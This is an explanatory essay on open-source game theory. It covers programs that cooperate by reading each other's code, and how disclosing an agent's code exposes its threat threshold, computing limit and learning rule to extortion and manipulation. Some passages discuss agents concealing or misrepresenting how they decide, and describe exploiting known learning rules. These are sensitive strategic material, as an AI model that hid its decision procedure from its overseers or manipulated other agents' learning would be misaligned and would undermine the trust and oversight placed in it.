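# Why revealing source code to a cooperation partner is a security risk for decision algorithms

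## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

Open-source game theory studies agents who can read each other's source code before they act. Source code here means any full description from which a reader could compute the agent's behaviour, such as the text of a program, the weights of a neural network, or perhaps even the bylaws of a company. It reveals the agent's decision algorithm, the procedure that turns what the agent knows into an action. The field's central result is that programs that can read each other can cooperate where ordinary rational players cannot, because each can check what the other will do. But a partner who can check that a program will cooperate may also be able to find out when it will concede, how much it computes and what private information it holds. The partner can then exploit the program, which means using knowledge of how it decides to gain at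 its expense.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Play D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Both players face the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

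On episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the game in a way that makes the payoffs easier to remember. Each player either adds 1 to their own account or adds 3 to the other's. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in his version gives the table above. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 and the partner gains 3, whatever the partner does. The exact payoffs vary between authors, but only their order matters for the dilemma.

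A promise to cooperate does not help here, because a player gets a payoff 1 higher by breaking it than by keeping it. Neither player can count on revenge or reputation either, because there is no second round and the payoffs already include everything the players care about.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing C or D directly. The players submit their programs without having seen each other's. A shared computer then runs both programs, and each receives the other's source code as input before selecting C or D. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that programs can read and compare.

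Write *p*(*q*) for the action that program *p* outputs when it receives the code of program *q*. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, player 1's payoff is

U₁(*p*, *q*) = u₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)),

where u₁ is simply player 1's entry in the table. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if no other program *p*′ gives U₁(*p*′, *q*) > U₁(*p*, *q*), and likewise for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The definition needs every program to finish and output an action, so Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops.

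The simplest cooperative program is older than the term. As Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described it in the 1980s (McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988). Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other is identical to my own source code:
        return C
    else:
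        return D
```

Two CliqueBots recognise each other as copies, cooperate, and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot detects the different code and defects. The player who switched then earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Defection still dominates cooperation in the payoff table, but a player can no longer switch to defection without changing the partner's action.

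Tennenholtz used the same device to prove a much broader result. Every pair of payoffs that the players could reach by independent (possibly random) choices is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided neither player gets less than the level to which the other could hold them down, which is 0 in the table. For example, both players might submit a file with the instruction "player 1 cooperates, player 2 cooperates half the time, and anybody whose partner's file differs from this one defects". Player 1 then averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. This favors player 2, but player 1 cannot gain by submitting a different program, because player 2 would then defect and player 1 would get at most 0. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect. Reading code therefore makes fair cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the players still have to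 settle on one of many equilibria.

CliqueBot's more immediate weakness is that changing a single comment is enough to make it defect, even though comments don't affect what the program does (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Each program then detects that the other's code differs from its own, and both players get 0 although they had the same rule in mind. An extra space has the same effect, as does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Two players who can talk beforehand may agree on an identical file, but programmers who work years apart, on programs that do more than play one toy game, are unlikely to produce one.

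A program could use a looser test that accepts more than exact copies. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of approved programs, and Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, defines a program that accepts similar programs as well as exact copies. But with a list, the programmer has to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on it. Cruder tests are worse. As Oesterheld recalled to Filan, many entries in a tournament held around 2014 checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway. A test that is both tolerant and safe has to assess what the other program will do, using its text only as evidence.

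### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues had their program look for a mathematical proof about the other's behaviour. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a version that a real computer could in principle run, since it considers only proofs up to a fixed length of *k* characters. Its name, DupocBot, abbreviates "defect unless proof of cooperation":

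```
DupocBot_k(other):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that other(DupocBot_k) = C:
            return C
    return D
```

If the opponent always cooperates, there is a short proof that it does, and DupocBot cooperates as long as *k* is large enough for that proof to fit. If the opponent always defects, DupocBot defects because there is no proof that the opponent cooperates (assuming that the proof system proves only truths). When *k* is too small for any proof to fit, DupocBot defects against every opponent.

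When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, each program returns C only if it finds a proof that the other returns C. Neither has any instruction to take the first step, so it seems that both searches must run to the end, find nothing, and return D. The required proof also seems to go on forever, since it would have to show that the other program proves that the first proves that the other proves, and so on, which would never fit into *k* characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members across several talks what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

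A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why they were wrong. If a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". The system can prove the conditional from the code, because if a proof of *P* within the length limit exists, the search will find it and the program will return C, which makes *P* true. So the system can prove *P*, the searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate. The endless tower is replaced by a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ has a proof, the two programs cooperate". From a proof of Ψ one could construct a proof that the programs cooperate, and that proof would make them cooperate, so Ψ is true. This argument is itself a proof of Ψ, so the programs cooperate. The argument looks circular but isn't,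 because the programs' cooperation is not one of its premises.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so it doesn't show that a program that stops searching after *k* characters will find one. In 2016, Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length, which guarantees cooperation when *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives DupocBot's cooperation with itself in a fully specified proof system and formalises the work in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

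Two DupocBots with large *k* also form a program equilibrium, in which each player earns 2. A player could earn more only by defecting while the other player's DupocBot cooperates, but DupocBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unlike CliqueBot, it can cooperate with a program that differs from it in comments, spacing or programming language, provided that the proof still fits within *k* characters.

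That condition gives each player a reason to make its code readable. DupocBot defects against any opponent whose cooperation it can't verify from the code it receives, including one that would in fact cooperate but whose code is too tangled to check.

The search may be impractical, because going through strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so two programs that both try the proof of their own cooperation first can finish in a fraction of a second. This works if the programmers anticipated each other's programs. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that two copies of DupocBot could cooperate on an ordinary computer if they searched by rules of thumb, as existing proof software does. They leave open how much the two implementations could differ before cooperation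 fails. A harder obstacle arises if the partner is a large neural network, because there may be no feasible way to prove much about its output, even when every weight is visible.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running it, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for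 repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. This program copies a simulated move instead of one from an earlier round.

It is easy to check that nobody gains by switching away. Suppose a player substitutes a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since the partner's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own costs 1, the player who switched earns

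3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

For any ε below two thirds, this payoff rises with *q*, so the best choice is full cooperation (*q* = 1), which yields an average payoff of 2. At ε = 5%, a constant defector averages 0.15. Oesterheld's program cooperates with that defector one time in twenty, so it is slightly exploitable, unlike DupocBot.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) recommend simulation for opponents that are hard to interpret, because a program can run a neural network without understanding it. With three players, however, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is nearly two when ε is small. They solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, which fixes in advance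 how deep the simulations can go.

### Functional decision theory

All of these programs follow fixed rules. An agent that reasons about what to do would have difficulty arriving at the same behaviour under the usual theory of rational choice, causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. Critch notes that a program benefits from its decision to cooperate before it outputs that decision, because the benefit comes from the partner having predicted it from the source code. The output comes too late to influence the partner, so a causal reasoner would defect, and a partner who had read its code would have predicted the defection.

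In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function. It chooses the output that would have the best results given that the same output appears wherever that function is computed, whether in a copy of the agent, a partner's simulation of it or a proof about it. Against an exact copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 0, so the agent cooperates. It defects against a program that always cooperates, because defecting yields 3 rather than 2, and against one that always defects, because defecting yields 0 rather than −1. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, but only the copy's choice depends on the agent's algorithm. Suppose that with probability *r* the partner's choice matches the agent's because it depends on the agent's algorithm, and that otherwise the two choices are independent. Cooperating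 then does better than defecting by 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1, which is positive only if *r* is above one third, so the agent needs some estimate of *r* to apply the theory.

Some have hoped to get that estimate from rationality alone. Howard set out an argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, and that each should therefore cooperate. Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and exploit those who play badly. Binmore's objection seems right for strangers. Even among relatives, as Oesterheld remarked to Filan, it is hard to say how alike two people's reasoning is. Agents that can read each other's source code can examine that reasoning instead of guessing at it, which is why an agent that follows functional decision theory has so much to gain from seeing its partner's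 code and from letting the partner see its own.

### What the model takes for granted

These results assume that the code a partner reads is the code that runs. Tennenholtz's set-up guarantees this because each player submits one file, which the shared computer both runs and shows to the other program. Critch and colleagues likewise assume that every agent has a valid copy of its own source code. Outside the model, a player could show DupocBot but run a program that always defects, collecting 3 while an honest partner gets −1. The dominance argument would then apply again. Barasz and colleagues identify the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial feature of their setting. Proving which code runs is a separate technical problem, as is partial transparency, in which a partner receives incomplete information about the program.

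The other assumption is that the reader uses the code only for this game. The formula for U₁ includes this assumption because it makes a player's payoff depend only on the two actions in the game. Oesterheld's example of a literal program game is a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities and publishes the system's code. A partner charity can check from the code that its own contributions will be matched. It can also keep the code, study how the system responds to pressure, and use what it learns in next year's negotiations, or pass the code to someone else who wants the money. U₁ doesn't include any of the resulting losses. Two programs may therefore be in equilibrium in the model even though one of their owners would have done better to keep the code private and accept a payoff of 0.

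## The argument from threats: why an agent hides the point at which it gives in

The clearest loss of this kind comes from threats. In *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong from when functional decision theory was new, the user bryjnar argues that anyone who has an agent's source code can work out how to extort it. The argument depends on the agent's capitulation threshold, which is how much harm must be threatened before it gives in to a demand.

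### The argument step by step

bryjnar starts from the need of functional decision theory for evidence about how a partner decides, which the partner can meet most simply by handing over its source code.

bryjnar then turns to threats. Many people try never to give in to them. Refusing is costly whenever a threatener follows through, but people with a reputation for refusing receive fewer threats. Nearly everyone makes an exception when the stakes are high enough. In bryjnar's example, somebody demands £100 and plausibly threatens to destroy the planet, and the sensible response is to pay. The exception does little damage to the general policy, because enormous threats are hard or expensive to prepare and so an agent can expect to face few of them.

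An agent would therefore do best if everyone believed that it never gives in, while it was actually willing to give in above some threshold. It would then receive no threats, and it could still save itself if an enormous one came anyway. Such an agent wants others to overestimate its threshold, and ideally to think it infinite. Anyone who knows the true threshold and can easily make a larger threat can exploit the agent. The source code contains the threshold, either as an explicit number or as something a reader can work out, so bryjnar concludes that simply handing over the code is out of the question.

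A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know whether the agent will cooperate, but not what it would do if somebody threatened to burn its house down. bryjnar accepts this and proposes an encryption protocol meant to convey only the first fact. Sharing the whole source code is dangerous because one decision algorithm usually governs both kinds of behaviour, so the partner also gets the point at which the agent gives in to threats.

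### What the threshold is worth to a threatener

Suppose a threatener demands 10 from an agent, and preparing a threat of harm *d* costs the threatener *d*/20 whether or not the agent pays. The agent pays if *d* is at least its threshold *T*, and otherwise refuses. An agent with a threshold of 100 will therefore accept a harm of 90 rather than pay 10. Once threatened, it would lose less by paying, but it refuses so that it receives fewer threats in the first place.

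If the threatener knows that *T* is 100, it threatens exactly 100, spends 5 and collects 10. Now suppose that it knows only that *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000. A threat of *d* then succeeds with probability *d*/1,000, and the expected profit is

10 × *d*/1,000 − *d*/20 = 0.01*d* − 0.05*d* = −0.04*d*.

Every threat up to 1,000 loses the threatener money on average, and larger ones only cost more, so the threatener makes none. The agent with a threshold of 100 saves 10 by keeping it private.

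Without the code, a threatener could still find the threshold by experiment. It might threaten 20, then 40, 60, 80 and 100, which costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and brings in 10 when the last threat works, for a net loss of 5. It then knows that 100 works and gains 5 each time it repeats that threat, so it breaks even on the second payment and profits from the third. A threatener who has read the code gains 5 on the first attempt. This is why bryjnar stresses that an agent with a known threshold is exploitable even by someone who can threaten it only once.

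bryjnar's practical advice is aimed at both routes. Agents should say little about how they make decisions and hide any evidence that they have given in before. They should also keep away from anyone who makes a series of escalating threats, since that person may be searching for the threshold. If questions about the past are unavoidable, an agent can refuse to confirm or deny anything, including things that would do it credit, so that no single refusal gives it away. bryjnar would extend this caution to every detail of how an agent works, including how much computing it does before it acts.

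The model and bryjnar's claim that it is safe to give in to enormous threats both assume that large threats cost more than small ones, which isn't always true. The economist Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that no threat is too large for deterrence, because a threatener doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds. Size is a drawback only if it makes the threat hard to believe. A country that already has nuclear weapons, or a thief who already has a company's files, may be able to threaten a huge harm for little more than it costs to threaten a small one. If every threat costs 4 whatever its size, the threatener can threaten 1,000 and collect 10 from every agent in the model, for a profit of 6, without knowing anybody's threshold. Hiding the threshold then gives no protection, and only agents that would refuse even a threat of 1,000 are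 safe.

### Agents that can afford to publish

Threatening an agent with a known threshold *T* costs *T*/20 and brings in 10, so it is profitable only if *T* is below 200. An agent with a threshold of 300 loses nothing by publishing it, because the threatener would have to spend 15 to collect 10.

An agent that never yields can even gain by publishing its source code. Threateners who believe that all thresholds lie below 100 will threaten everyone with a harm of 100, expecting a profit of 5 each time. If they follow through, the agent that never yields will suffer that harm, though they would have left it alone if they had read its code. Schelling gives the example of trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock system. A robber who reads the sign knows that threatening the driver is pointless, so the driver is safer.

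The agent with a threshold of 300 is also a problem for bryjnar's account of what an agent should want. Nobody in the model has a reason to threaten it, and it can still give in to a threat of 10,000. It gets both advantages bryjnar describes without deceiving anyone. But if it publishes a fixed threshold, it can be exploited by somebody who demands 50 instead of 10, since a threat of 300 takes only 15 to make. The agent should therefore publish a ratio instead, and yield only if the threatened harm is more than 20 times the demand, because anyone who makes such a threat spends more than he collects.

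The ratio is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of what threats cost. If somebody finds a way to prepare them for *d*/50, a threat of 300, the published threshold, costs only 6, so it becomes profitable to use one to demand 10. The agent can change its policy if it finds out in time, but other people still have the old code and may be able to predict much of the new code from it. If thresholds are private and spread evenly up to 1,000, threats still lose 0.01*d* on average at the new price. A secret threshold leaves some room for error about the costs of threats, which is probably a better reason for keeping it secret than the one bryjnar gives.

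### What a threatener can infer from silence

Secrecy protects agents with low thresholds only as long as agents with high thresholds keep quiet too. If every agent with a threshold above 200 publishes it, a threatener can infer that the silent ones have thresholds below 200. These are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200, so a threat of *d* succeeds with probability *d*/200 and the expected profit is

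10 × *d*/200 − *d*/20 = 0.

Threateners no longer expect the loss that kept them away, so a slightly larger demand is enough to make threats worthwhile. A threatener who demands 11 instead of 10 gains 1 by threatening every silent agent with 200, since all of them will pay.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, analysed a market in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product, and Grossman published the same insight that year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the usual reasoning. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience concludes that the silent firms don't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

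Disclosure of thresholds usually unravels only partway. A seller with the second-best product gets a better price by proving its quality, but an agent with a threshold of 150 gains nothing by proving it, because the threatener will still spend 7.5 to collect 10. Agents with thresholds below 200 therefore tend to stay silent whatever the others do.

Agents with a high threshold may still want to publish it if they would otherwise refuse threats and suffer the damage. Suppose that a threatener demands 10, and that half of the silent agents have a threshold of 40 and the other half a threshold of 160. A threat of 40 costs 2 to make and succeeds half the time, for an average profit of 3. A threat of 160 costs 8 and always succeeds, for a profit of 2. The threatener therefore chooses 40. The agents with a threshold of 160 refuse, and each loses 40 if the threatener follows through. They would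 do better to publish their threshold, because the threatener would then threaten 160 and they would pay only 10. Once they publish, the threatener knows that every agent still silent will give in at 40.

Silence is this revealing only if two conditions hold. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Grossman and Milgrom's result requires that sellers cannot lie and that disclosing costs them nothing. Source code meets the first condition only if the reader can tell that the agent runs it, which bryjnar sets aside in a footnote as a separate problem. It rarely meets the second, because the code reveals much besides the threshold. An agent with a threshold of 500 may keep its code private to protect its negotiating plans, and a threatener who takes its silence as a sign of weakness will be wrong.

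Similar doubts protect sellers in other markets. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken consider a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether the tests went badly or were inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with inconclusive results. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes another exception, in which the firm doesn't know what its audience would like to hear. Different audiences can also react differently to a published threshold. A hospital that proved it would never pay to recover stolen patient records would discourage ransomware gangs, but it might also lose patients.

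Methods that let an agent reveal less can therefore expose weak agents. An agent that could prove "my threshold is above 200" and nothing else would have little reason to stay silent. If such proofs were easy to produce, all the strong agents would use them, and the weak ones could no longer hide their weakness by staying silent, as they could when agents had to publish everything or nothing.

### Hiding as a bluff

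Another objection is that hiding a threshold is a bluff, and other reasoners will expect it. If every agent wants others to think it never yields, every agent will say so, including those that would give in to the first serious threat. A threatener who has thought about this will ignore these claims. An agent can't gain the false reputation for never yielding that bryjnar considers ideal with such a threatener, unless it has evidence besides its word.

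However, the numerical model doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. The threatener may be exactly right that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 and still lose 0.04*d* on average, because it can't tell which agents are weak. Enough tougher agents look the same from outside to protect the agent with a threshold of 100.

The protection fails when too few of the agents who claim never to yield are telling the truth. Suppose 60% of them have a threshold of 100 and the other 40% are honest. The threatener loses 5 by making a threat of 100 and gains 6 on average in return, so it goes ahead. It would not make the threat if fewer than half of the agents would give in. So the objection shows that an agent can't count on fooling anyone, but it doesn't show that the agent should publish its threshold.

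The honest 40% have more reason to complain, since they refuse and suffer the harm. Here, secrecy about thresholds leads to threats that everyone would have avoided with better information. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that the same problem appears in theories of war. Fearon (1995) argued in a classic article that rational parties may fight because each has private information about its chances of winning and an incentive to misrepresent it.

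### Committing never to yield

Agents that truly never yield can gain so much from publishing that it matters whether an agent can turn itself into one. Clifton gives a simple threat game in which the threatener can commit to carrying out its threat, though committing lowers its payoff. The target's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
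| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

A target that faces a threat loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing. The threatener gains 5 if the target gives in, loses 2 if it refuses, and gets 0 if it makes no threat. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: either the threatener threatens and the target gives in, or the target is set to refuse and the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener thinks that the target will give in with probability *q*, it expects 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2 from a threat, so it should threaten if *q* is above two sevenths. To deter it, the target would have to convince it that the probability of refusal is more than five sevenths.

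Commitment matters to the threatener too. If the two sides meet only once and the threatener can change its mind, it has no reason to carry out a threat after the target has refused when doing so would hurt it. A target that sees this can safely refuse. Clifton lists several ways around this problem. A threatener may build a record of following through, or it may remove its own option to back down. People also often punish unfair treatment even when it hurts them, and *Credible Threats* (2025) bases a theory of credibility on such anger and frustration, whereas earlier formal work assumed the power to commit. A program whose code others can read can commit more directly by including an instruction to carry out the threat. Readable code thus makes both threats and refusals more credible, and the outcome depends heavily on which side commits first.

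Schelling advises the target to commit itself first, because a threat can then no longer change its behaviour and can only make the mutual damage certain. The target could do this by staking its reputation on refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that someone who publicly announces that she will never give in would lose credibility by giving in, which makes it more believable that she won't. The United States uses its public policy on ransoms in this way.

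Schelling also remarks that a commitment usually has to rest on a principle to be convincing, because nobody believes a negotiator will hold to one exact number when the next is so close. This may be why people say they never give in to threats, rather than that they give in only above some figure. A program doesn't have this problem, because a reader can check a figure in its code as easily as a principle, so a published ratio can be as firm a commitment as a flat refusal.

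A target that wants to commit first must not let its decision depend too heavily on the threatener's code. Suppose the target's program reads that code and chooses the best response to it. The threatener can then submit a program that always threatens and never reads the target's code. The target's program gives in, because the threat will come whatever it does and −5 is better than −10. If it had been written to refuse without reading anything, a threatener that reads code before deciding would not have threatened it. Reading the other program's code made cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it puts the target at a disadvantage. Schelling noticed that in bargaining by letter, a party that everyone knows to be unreachable has a similar advantage, because nothing the other side writes can deter it from committing.

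The threatener can reason in the same way. If both sides submit programs that ignore each other, one threatens, the other refuses, and the target ends up with −10 and the threatener with −2. Clifton discusses this danger as a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit before the other. It is unclear whether transparency makes such races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may notice preparations for a dangerous commitment and be able to respond. But Clifton also points out that a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver can't see him do it.

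### When the threat comes anyway

Even a target that has proved it will never yield may suffer harm, because the threatener may care about what other people see. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets, one of whom resists. Hurting that one shows the other nineteen that the threats are serious. With the figures from the earlier model, a threat of 100 against the resister costs the extortionist 5 and brings in nothing, but it may protect a profit of 5 from each of the others, or 95 in total, so the extortionist may even be glad that somebody resisted. But when many threateners face a single target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, the target has good reason to resist even when this does it great harm, because giving in once would encourage the others to try, and the threateners have no other targets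 to impress.

Whether never yielding is a good policy therefore depends on how often threats come anyway and how much harm they do. Suppose an agent with a public threshold of 100 would pay 20 threateners 10 each every year, for a total of 200. If it commits never to yield, these 20 leave it alone, but once in ten years somebody attacks regardless and does 1,000 of harm. That averages 100 a year, which is less than the 200 it would have paid, so the commitment is worth making. If the harm is 10,000, the average is 1,000 a year and the agent would have done better to keep paying. bryjnar's threat to the planet is an extreme case, and hardly anyone would want to build an agent that let that threat be carried out to save £100. An agent that yields only when the harm is more than 20 times the demand would pay in such cases and still refuse the 20 ordinary threateners, provided that 20 is still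 the right ratio.

Clifton also discusses a proposal by Baumann that would make such threats harmless if carried out, instead of deterring them. The target adopts a surrogate goal, which it doesn't really value, and commits to responding to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against its real goal. In Clifton's example, a threatener that is refused loses 1.9 if it threatened the surrogate goal and 2 if it threatened the real one. If the target gives in, the threatener gets 5 either way. The threatener therefore has no reason to threaten the real goal. The target still loses 5 when it gives in, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, it loses nothing it cares about, instead of losing 10. This only works if the threatener believes that the target will really respond to threats against the surrogate goal. A target that kept all its code secret would have to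 convince the threatener some other way.

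## What else a reader of the code can use: computing limits, learning rules and offline simulation

A threatener needs only one number from an agent's source code, but the code also shows how long the agent computes before it acts and how it learns from experience. Anyone who has the code can also run a private copy of the agent. A reader can use any of these to exploit even an agent that nobody can profitably threaten.

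### A known computing limit

Real agents cannot follow an ideal decision theory exactly, because working out the best choice can take more computation than they have available. Instead, they run an approximation for some number of steps, *N*, and act on the result. Someone who knows *N* can build a problem just complicated enough for the approximation to fail.

Suppose an agent judges contracts by adding up the monthly payments, one month per computing step, and accepts if the total after *N* steps is positive. If *N* is 12, an exploiter who has read the code can offer a contract that pays the agent 1 a month for 12 months and then charges it 100 in month 13. The agent computes a total of 12, accepts, and loses 88.

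Now suppose that drafting a contract costs the exploiter 5, and that it knows only that *N* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. A contract with *m* monthly payments before the charge fools the agent only if *N* is at most *m*, so the exploiter's expected profit is

(*m*/1,000) × (100 − *m*) − 5.

The best choice is *m* = 50, which gives 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, so no such contract is worth drafting. An exploiter who has read the code earns 100 − 12 − 5 = 83.

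The agent could refuse any contract it can't compute to the end. This stops the trick, but a reader of the code can exploit the refusal too. A rival bidder who helps to write the terms of a public tender can add clauses until the tender takes *N* + 1 steps to evaluate. The agent then stays away and the rival wins unopposed. Refusing is still the better default, because missing a good contract usually does less harm than signing a ruinous one. DupocBot has a default of this kind, so anyone who knows its limit on proof length can write a cooperative program that it will fail to recognise as cooperative.

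Keeping *N* secret helps in the contract example because every extra month costs the exploiter 1. But many problems take much less computation to set than to solve. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. An exploiter who chose the primes could offer a bet on the last digit of the smaller one. It wouldn't need to know *N*, because with very little extra computation it could choose primes so large that no agent with a plausible *N* could factor the product. Hiding a computing limit, like hiding a capitulation threshold, therefore protects the agent only if going past the limit is a large burden for the exploiter.

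### A known learning rule

A reader who knows an agent's learning rule can choose what the agent learns, so being able to stop doing whatever loses it money doesn't necessarily make the agent safer.

The usual standard for a learning rule is regret. Suppose a player chooses one of several options in each of *T* rounds. Write *r*(*i*, *t*) for the payoff that option *i* would have given in round *t*, and *i*ₜ for the option the player actually chose. Then

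regret = maxᵢ Σₜ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σₜ *r*(*i*ₜ, *t*).

Regret is how much more the player would have earned by sticking to the single best option throughout. A learning rule is no-regret if its expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, whatever the other side does. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study how much a seller can earn from a buyer who follows such a rule. They cite an earlier study that found advertisers' behaviour in Bing's auctions largely consistent with no-regret learning.

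Most standard learning rules, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3, are mean-based, which means they almost never pick an option whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than the best option's. This makes a buyer who uses such a rule easy to lure.

In one of their examples, with the amounts multiplied by four, the item is worth 1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter, at random. The seller could charge a fixed price of 1, 2 or 4. Each of these earns 1 per round on average, which comes to 1,200 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller gives the item away to anyone who makes the top bid for the first 600 rounds and charges 4 for it in the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate tally for each value:

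- When the item is worth 4, the buyer gains in the free rounds and breaks even afterwards, so it always bids.
- When the item is worth 2, the buyer gains 2 in each free round and loses 2 in each later one. Its tally reaches zero only at the very end, so it also always bids.
- When the item is worth 1, the buyer gains 1 in each free round and loses 3 in each later one. The gains last until about round 800, and then it stops bidding.

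The seller therefore sells at 4 in every round from 601 to 800, earning 800, and in half of the rounds from 801 to 1,200, earning another 800. This brings its total to 1,600 instead of 1,200. The buyer still meets the no-regret standard, because neither always bidding nor never bidding would have earned it more at any of the three values. Compared with a steady price of 1, the buyer's gain falls from 1,200 to 600.

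Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more bidding options can take almost all of the item's value to the buyer, which is 2,400 in this example. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller only needs to know that the buyer's learning rule is mean-based. If the buyer never bids more than the item is worth to it, the seller can still get 1,400 in the example by lowering its minimum price over time.

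Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying 4 for an item worth 2 is less foolish than it seems, because it can't know whether the high prices will last. They also construct a no-regret rule that resists the seller by adding a requirement: the buyer must also have no regret about not acting as it would if the item were worth less to it. Under this rule, a buyer to whom the item is worth 2 would notice that it does better by stopping at round 800, as it does when the item is worth 1. Against such a buyer, the seller can earn essentially no more than it would with the best fixed price.

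Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis from auctions to two-player games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player gets by publicly committing to a strategy before the other player makes its best reply. They prove that a player facing a no-regret learner can always get very nearly this value per round, provided each of the learner's options is sometimes better than the alternatives. Against a mean-based learner, the player can sometimes get more. In a simplified version of their example, the informed player picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

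| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The informed player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, so the Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left. By round 500, playing Left in every round would have earned the learner a total of 5, Right 0 and Mid −500. Once the informed player switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's within a few rounds. Mid is now the learner's best option in each round, but its total takes all 500 remaining rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right almost to the end, and the informed player collects about 990, or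 roughly 1 per round.

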